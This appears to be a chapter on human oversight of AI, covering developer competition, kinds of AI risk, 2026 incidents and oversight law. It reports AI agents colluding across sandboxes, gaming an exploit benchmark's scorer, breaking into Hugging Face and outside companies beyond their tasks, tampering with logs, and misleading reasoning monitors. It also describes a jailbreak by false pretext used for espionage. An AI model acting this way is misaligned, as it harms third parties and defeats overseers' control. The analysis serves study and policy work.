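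Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too limited to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. This resembles the problem Amdahl described, because a test that takes a fixed amount of time falls behind when development speeds up. Anthropic also said that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that a company acting alone might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards.

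Competition was also part of the explanation. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledges that this had not yet happened.

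The two-firm table captures only part of this reasoning. In the table, a firm cuts review to earn more, whereas Anthropic argues that pausing while its rivals continue might make the world less safe. Anthropic could be right, but any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and most probably think they are. The biology tests would also have been hard to interpret even if Anthropic had no competitors.

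The new policy commits Anthropic to publish nonbinding safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. Other commitments apply only when the company can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. In the two-firm example, a promise of this kind could let both firms keep their reviews, if each can check on the other and believes its promises. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its earlier commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. If rivals share that view, agreements based on promises will be harder to reach.

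Companies don't always race. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyberattack capabilities. Anthropic, traditionally the more cautious of the two in public, said its own most capable models didn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted the role reversal. OpenAI delayed its model without waiting for Anthropic to do the same, which the simple game doesn't predict.

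The restraint was limited. About three weeks after news of the delay, OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra broadly, initially reserving its strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers. Meanwhile, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic updated its models in response to complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. Both companies were preparing to go public, so they had to convince investors that they were growing and governments that they were safe.

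By November the disagreement had spread inside the companies. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, or even to stop training new ones. Some feared executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and had already delayed one model's training to improve security.

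These delays are evidence against a pure race, because a company earns nothing directly from a model it doesn't sell, though it can still use the model to do research faster. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was using an unreleased model "heavily" in August for coding, agent work and generating data. The company described it as one of many experimental versions it never meant to release, so keeping it private wasn't necessarily a safety decision.

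Keeping a model private does not mean that anyone supervises it more closely. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased models. Anthropic warns in its policy that models used extensively inside AI companies may be able to influence both how their successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. A company that withholds a model from customers but lets it do much of the company's research therefore still has to review that work, and it has the same reason, under Amdahl's law, to cut the review short.

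## Risks from the system and risks from its users

Human oversight works best against a system that departs from its instructions. It helps much less when the person giving the instructions wants to do harm, because that person is often also the one supervising the system. The benefit of better oversight therefore depends on whether the risk comes from the system or from its users.

### Three kinds of risk

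In the late 2010s, most writers on AI policy divided the dangers of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which people use a working system unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this leaves out harm from the situation a technology creates. Their example was Europe's railways before the First World War. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

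AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. A country that relies on hidden submarines may lose confidence in them if a rival's AI becomes much better at tracking them. In a crisis, its leaders might feel pressure to strike first, even though no AI system has failed and nobody wants a war.

Technical risk is the risk that a system causes harm by behaving in ways its developers and users did not intend. Human-use risk comes from people using a working system maliciously or carelessly. Structural risk comes from incentives and competition, such as the pressure on firms to cut review, rather than from a single failure or bad user.

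Later lists divide the risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts them into malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks, which are the effects of widespread use across society and the economy. It lists automation bias as a systemic risk, although a doctor who accepts an AI system's wrong diagnosis without checking it is also a careless user. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, records whether a person or an AI system causes each harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after release. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* groups risks largely by what they affect, such as public information or critical systems. This helps a power company prepare for an attack from any source, but we need to know the cause of an attack to judge whether oversight would have prevented it.

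| | Technical risk | Human-use risk | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who intends the harm? | No developer or user | A malicious user, or nobody if the user is careless | Usually nobody |
| Would better human control prevent it? | Often | Not if the malicious user has the control | Rarely, unless competitors act together |
| What evidence would reveal it? | Tests, logs, written reasoning and near misses | Account records and reports from victims | Trends across many firms or countries |

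Near misses are especially valuable because they reveal technical problems before anyone gets hurt, but often only the developer knows about them. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### A perfectly obedient system

Suppose 1,000 people each give an AI agent one job, and 10 of them want to do harm. Model A refuses 8 of the 10 harmful jobs but does damage that nobody asked for in 20 of the 990 honest ones. Model B always does exactly what its user wants.

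| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental harms | 20 | 0 |
| Deliberate harms | 2 | 10 |
| All harms | 22 | 10 |
| Total damage, if a deliberate harm is five times as bad as an accident | 30 | 50 |

In this example, giving users complete control removes the technical risk but multiplies the number of deliberate harms by five. Model B causes fewer harms overall, but more total damage if a deliberate harm is more than 2.5 times as bad as an accident. That is plausible for cyberattacks, because an attacker chooses a valuable target and keeps trying, whereas an accident may hit something unimportant.

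A developer can try to reduce both risks by limiting users' control over the model, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests. But this gives the developer power over what everyone else can do with the model, so the developer also has to be trustworthy.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents ran in separate sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and were not supposed to communicate. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into using the intended flaw.

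Agents that got stuck on their tasks looked for other ways to pass. One left a request for help where agents on other tasks could see it, and agents began using that place as a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

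Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to get the answers. Agents on the board had soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without using the intended flaws. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and expected the scorer to examine their records and reject any flag obtained any other way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so they could have passed with the flags they already had.

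Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 had shown interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and that this was the main motive for about 60. It also found that 21 wanted to help other agents. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to the others.

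OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to agents looking for solutions online, which it calls a primary driver. The difference matters for prevention because protecting the answers better would stop an agent that wants to copy them, but not one that already has them and is trying to deceive the scorer.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a person. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the main model involved had rewarded complicated forms of cheating, and that these had become more common during the run.

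Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so this was a technical failure, but people at OpenAI had made the attack easier. The company already used AI monitors to read the reasoning of many of its models, but it didn't run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. In late May, one team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant this was. They had the affected service rebuilt, which happened to erase the board, but agents created a new one soon after the tests resumed.

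OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attackers had run on the same model. The model made errors that took the investigators some time to notice, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The attackers had also tampered with about 7% of the records, although every case the investigators found was a small test.

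According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigations of this kind to examine whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. This investigation was not allowed to cover either question, so its findings about what the agents did are much firmer than any conclusion about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, in which a system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The July attack didn't go that far, because people could still cut off the agents' access and stop the tests. But it showed that agents could work together for days on a project no person had assigned. OpenAI now treats loss-of-control incidents as possible with today's models.

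### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a model had to find a flag on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup error had left the tests connected.

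| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | Decided that it was using a copy of the whole internet, but stopped when it realised its mistake |
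| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded users' data and deleted records at a company with a similar name to the fictional target | Recognised the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in the same depth |

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from what they had written. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence about whether the target was real. Clearer signs of a real target made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the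 evidence was unmistakable.

The researchers also showed other copies of Mythos 5 single results from the incident, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. The company found no coordination between agents, no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the exercise. That makes these incidents less alarming than the attack on Hugging Face, where agents pursued a shared project and altered their own records.

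In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated. Written reasoning can therefore mislead an overseer even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The faulty setup therefore does not fully explain the model's behaviour.

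### Attackers who control their tools

The clearest risk from users is deliberate misuse. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group, which the company believes worked for the Chinese state, used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a few. The operators told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and the operators stepped in for a handful of important decisions.

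By the usual standards, the attackers had good oversight of their agent, Claude, since they approved the critical steps and could stop it at any time. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. A more reliable and obedient model would have helped them. Anthropic discovered the campaign because Claude ran on the company's own service, where Anthropic could see the activity and close the accounts. Anthropic didn't publish the technical data that outside researchers would need to check its description of the campaign.

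The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that criminal groups and state-linked attackers are using general-purpose AI, though it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same skill to repair software, so a developer that removed that skill from a model would hinder defenders as well as attackers.

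Restricted access is meant to help defenders without helping attackers. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2, which has different safeguards. Anthropic can therefore limit dangerous uses by the general public without training a weaker model.

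Requiring approval reduces human-use risk only if Anthropic can tell honest applicants from dishonest ones and approved users protect their accounts. A small security firm without approval may lose help it needs. The safeguards can also reduce technical risk. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Fable 5, an earlier public model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The tests ran without those classifiers, as tests of a model's full abilities usually do.

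Restricting access may help only temporarily. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon be as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face.

### What a developer loses by releasing weights

When a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can keep records, close an account, improve a safeguard or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers can't recall such models, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that misuse is harder to trace because there may be nobody monitoring how the models are used. If the espionage group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer would have had no account to close and probably no sign of the misuse.

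Publishing a model's weights also makes it easier for outsiders to audit the model. Anyone can download the Qwen models, for example, so outside researchers could look for readable neurons in them. But the developer gives up most of its power to monitor and intervene, partly because users can keep their prompts private from it. This trade-off may be worthwhile for technical risk, since more people can look for faults. It is much less attractive for deliberate misuse, because an outsider who discovers a dangerous ability can't withdraw the copies that people already have.

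### Surveillance and the Pentagon dispute

Tools for overseeing AI can also help people watch each other. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records from its tests and training for further incidents. A first pass picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes each, a person would have needed about 380 working years to review them.

Anthropic was searching its own records, but a government could use similar methods on its citizens' messages. Mass surveillance has traditionally required many people to read what the state collects, and some of them might refuse or tell a journalist. A capable and perfectly obedient AI system would remove both obstacles, and although it would be under complete human control, very few people would have that control.

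Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about surveillance. The government refused to accept any limits on its use of Claude and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Courts have ruled differently on the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

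Both sides wanted human control over Claude but disagreed about who should have it. The military has reason to worry about a supplier that could change a model or restrict its use during an operation, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide how a country defends itself. But if a supplier can't set limits, the main protection against government misuse is the law, which may not yet cover what AI makes possible. A limit that protects the public from one user's misuse can also make the system less dependable for that user, and better engineering can't settle whether protection or dependability matters more.

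### Whether people cause every AI risk

One could argue that all AI risk is human-use risk, because people design, train and deploy AI systems. Calling a harm an "accident" can also make it sound like nobody's fault when someone was negligent.

A 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian supports this objection. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. The crash resulted from a careless decision rather than a technical failure, and the incentives behind that decision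 might have led other engineers to do the same.

The incidents of 2026 also combined both kinds of risk. OpenAI left its tests unmonitored, and Anthropic ran exercises that someone had connected to the internet by mistake. According to TechSpot, Anthropic blamed a "failure of operational security" but admitted that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

Human carelessness does not fully explain the Mythos 5 incident. When Anthropic recreated the conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The human mistake was the same each time, so the difference came from the models.

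The danger also depends on how people set up the model. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it. Running the model with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Neither company's numbers reliably predict how models will behave in real use, since models may act differently when they recognise a simulation. But the numbers do show that developers can reduce the danger by changing either the model or the conditions in which it runs.

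The objection is therefore right about responsibility. The World Internet Conference recommends dividing responsibility according to each party's actual control over models, permissions and applications, and by that standard OpenAI and Anthropic were responsible for much of what happened in their tests. But more careful people would not necessarily be enough. A customer who uses an agent to repair a live website can't disconnect it from the internet, as a developer can with a test, and so has to depend partly on how the model behaves.

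## Regulation that requires human oversight

A law that requires every firm to keep human review could remove the competitive pressure to cut it, but only if regulators can tell whether reviewers check the work or just approve it. The best-known European rules cover the use of AI to make decisions about people. Newer rules in Europe and the United States apply to the companies that build the most capable models.

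### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as employment, education, policing, migration and access to essential services. Annex I adds AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act classifies systems as high-risk based on their purpose, not their capability. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it is simple, whereas Claude Code was not high-risk when it rewrote Bun. The Act exempts Annex III systems that don't materially influence decisions, such as one that only puts documents into a standard format, unless they profile people.

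The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the amended text. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. The people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
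- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

This list is better than a requirement for an off-switch alone. The duties on understanding and monitoring would have helped Wiener's factory owner, who didn't know that he should stop. But the Act qualifies the whole list with "as appropriate and proportionate", so much of what it requires will depend on later standards and court decisions.

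The provision on automation bias is weak. A provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers accept wrong answers, or to reduce that rate. Awareness may not help much, given the earlier evidence that training and instructions did not prevent the bias.

Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a wanted face. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9%. But some false matches look so much like the wanted person that they fool every reviewer, so adding a second one doesn't help. If these make up 20% of all false matches, and each reviewer independently confirms an eighth of the rest,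 each still confirms 30% of the total, but both confirm about 21%.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception may remove the safeguard where people need it most.

### Duties on the organisations that use AI

The Act calls an organisation that uses a high-risk system a deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers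 must tell workers before using such a system on them, and deployers of Annex III systems must tell people subject to decisions made with those systems that AI was involved.

These duties cover several of the conditions that Gaube and colleagues set out for successful oversight, including authority and skill, but not time. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and sets no limit on how many cases one person may review. If a bank gives one employee 2,000 recommendations to approve in an eight-hour day, the employee has about 14 seconds for each. A regulator could argue that this employee lacks "the necessary support", but could not cite a numerical limit in the law.

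None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

| High-risk systems | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
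| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the postponement partly to delays in the technical standards that companies need to show compliance. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has already issued its own guidance, the *Human oversight guideline*.

The Omnibus also weakened a more general duty that has applied since February 2025. Organisations originally had to do their best to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they only have to support staff in developing that understanding, and needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The separate requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems remains, but companies preparing for it are under less pressure to train people early.

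### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

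The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person who does very little. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they adopted in 2018, which say that human involvement must be meaningful and not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

Courts have treated decisions as automated despite nominal human review. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court reviewed Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. It treated the staff's involvement as little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what its reviewers knew or were qualified to judge. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Having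 a lender's employee simply follow the score therefore doesn't take the process outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

The test would be stronger if companies had to measure how many of the system's errors their reviewers catch. A low overturn rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because the system may usually be right. An independent audit can settle the question by measuring how often the system is wrong. If the audit finds that 5% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers overturn only 0.1%, then reviewers catch at most 2% of the errors. Neither Article 22 nor the 2018 guidelines set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

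### Ben Green's criticism

Ben Green thinks that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. He argued that all three approaches assume people can reliably spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that experiments contradict this assumption.

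His second objection is that the promise of human oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about an inaccurate tool by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. The official then gets the blame for mistakes, even though senior managers chose the tool and a vendor built it. The use of COMPAS, the risk-scoring tool that Rudin criticised, illustrates the objection. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing if they received written warnings about the tool's limits and didn't treat the score as decisive. The court didn't require evidence that judges could recognise a wrong score.

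Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to institutions in two stages. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

For example, a benefits office might want software that flags suspected fraud. It could have its staff review 500 old cases, including 50 that the software had wrongly flagged. If staff cleared only 10 of those 50, the office couldn't present their review as an adequate safeguard. It would have to improve the review or the software, or abandon the plan.

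The AI Act has drawn similar complaints. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Article 14 relies on oversight without evidence that it works. A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warned that too many people see oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody checks its work.

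Defenders can reply that Article 14 isn't meant to make up for a bad system. High-risk systems must also meet requirements on accuracy, data quality and risk management, and the article presents oversight as especially important for risks that remain after those requirements are met. It also requires that people can oversee a system *effectively*. On a strict reading, a provider whose overseers can't catch errors has broken the law, whatever controls it gave them.

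Johann Laux offers a different defence in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He accepts that overseers are fallible and may have bad incentives. Democracies have the same problem with officials, but they keep them and constrain them through limited terms, collective decisions and outside scrutiny. Laux would design AI oversight on similar principles. He also separates people whose input forms part of a decision from people who correct decisions afterwards, because the two groups fail in different ways.

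These replies weaken the case against requiring any oversight, but they don't supply the evidence Green demands. The strict reading of "effectively" would come close to his proposal, yet the Act doesn't specify how a provider must prove effectiveness. If the unfinished standards require only training materials and a stop button, he will have been largely right. His proposal has a weakness too. Staff who catch errors in a trial may become less alert after months of correct results, so an agency would have to repeat the test while the system is in use.

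Human review also serves a purpose that accuracy scores don't measure. A person who has lost a benefit may want to explain circumstances that the system never recorded. Even an official who is poor at finding the system's errors can listen, if they have the time and the power to change the decision.

### Rules for the most capable models

A hospital or bank can supervise how it uses a model but can't make the model's reasoning readable or its weights secure. Rules for the most capable models therefore apply to their developers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for models that pose "systemic risk". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover similar topics.

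| | EU code, safety chapter | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Signatories with models presumed to pose systemic risk, generally above 10²⁵ training operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as California |
| Publication | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports where necessary; fuller versions go to the EU's AI Office | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same as California |
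| Testing | Tests for weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and loss-of-control risks, normally with outside evaluators | The developer sets and discloses its own tests; no compulsory outside audit | Much the same as California |
| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 72 hours, or sooner in an emergency |
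| Position in December 2026 | Voluntary, but the AI Act's own duties on these developers have applied since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

Signing the EU code is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. A developer that doesn't sign still has to assess and reduce systemic risks, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine it or require it to withdraw a model from the European market. Illinois has gone further than California and New York. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the state's bill, SB 315, stands out for requiring independent audits.

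All these rules give outsiders more information, but they do much less to make a developer preserve oversight as its models improve. The EU code calls for developers to examine whether people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, and it includes transparency into the model's written reasoning as one possible safeguard. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around the developer's oversight. It also makes deception by a model a reportable incident if the deception undermines the developer's controls outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

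None of the three rules requires a minimum level of monitorability, so the drop that OpenAI reported for Astra wouldn't clearly have broken any of them by itself. A European regulator could have asked OpenAI to show that its remaining safeguards were enough. In California, SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow the safety framework it publishes, but OpenAI writes that framework and can change it later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore does little to stop a company from weakening its safety promises, though it makes it harder to break them quietly.

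### The FRONTIER Act

The main AI safety bill before the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create stronger powers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duty:

| Developer | Size | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents |
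| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed evaluator for continuing assessment |

The yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. The licensed evaluator judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, and can see unredacted records at any time. The evaluator's role goes beyond SB 53, because a very large developer couldn't satisfy the evaluator merely by following a weak framework.

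However, the bill defines "good enough" as safeguards that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard becomes easier to meet as a model becomes more useful. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a model that brings $20 billion in benefits passes when the chance of catastrophe is below 2%, and one that brings $200 billion passes when it is below 20%. Regulators could set stricter minimum requirements under the bill, but the definition itself lets a developer meet the standard by making a model more capable instead of improving oversight.

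The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, requires an applicant for an evaluator's licence to explain how its methods will keep up with changes in technology. A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, must revoke the licence if technology makes those methods obsolete. If monitors could no longer learn much from a model's written reasoning, an evaluator that still depended on it could lose its licence. This is the closest the bill comes to requiring oversight to keep pace with capability, although the duty falls on the evaluator.

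The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, the model might fall below the threshold, and Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

### Anthropic's rival draft

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Both proposals require outside evaluation and would override some state laws, but they differ on who may evaluate a model and who may stop it.

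| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a licence, which the government can revoke | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | The Commerce Secretary issues an order, which the developer can then challenge | The Commerce Department must first persuade a federal court |
| State law | Overrides rules on frontier-model transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides similar rules and also prevents states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

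**Licensing.** Developers would choose their own evaluators, so evaluators would have a reason to be lenient. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, expects evaluators without licensing standards to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Under FRONTIER, an evaluator loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it shows that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to carry out.

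The threat of losing its licence deters an evaluator from leniency only if the chance of being caught is high enough. If leniency brings an evaluator $1 million in extra fees and losing its licence would cost it $20 million, leniency pays unless the chance of losing the licence exceeds 5%. Catastrophes are too rare to expose many bad evaluations, so the government would have to inspect evaluators' work itself. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, supports the licensing scheme because evaluators could improve their methods without a new law. Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards earlier.

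Both proposals reserve the power to block a model for extreme dangers, with thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Under FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could get a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

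Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, under Anthropic's draft, the danger would also have to involve a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim adds that the court would decide without deferring to the Commerce Department or to evaluators, and would have to weigh how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

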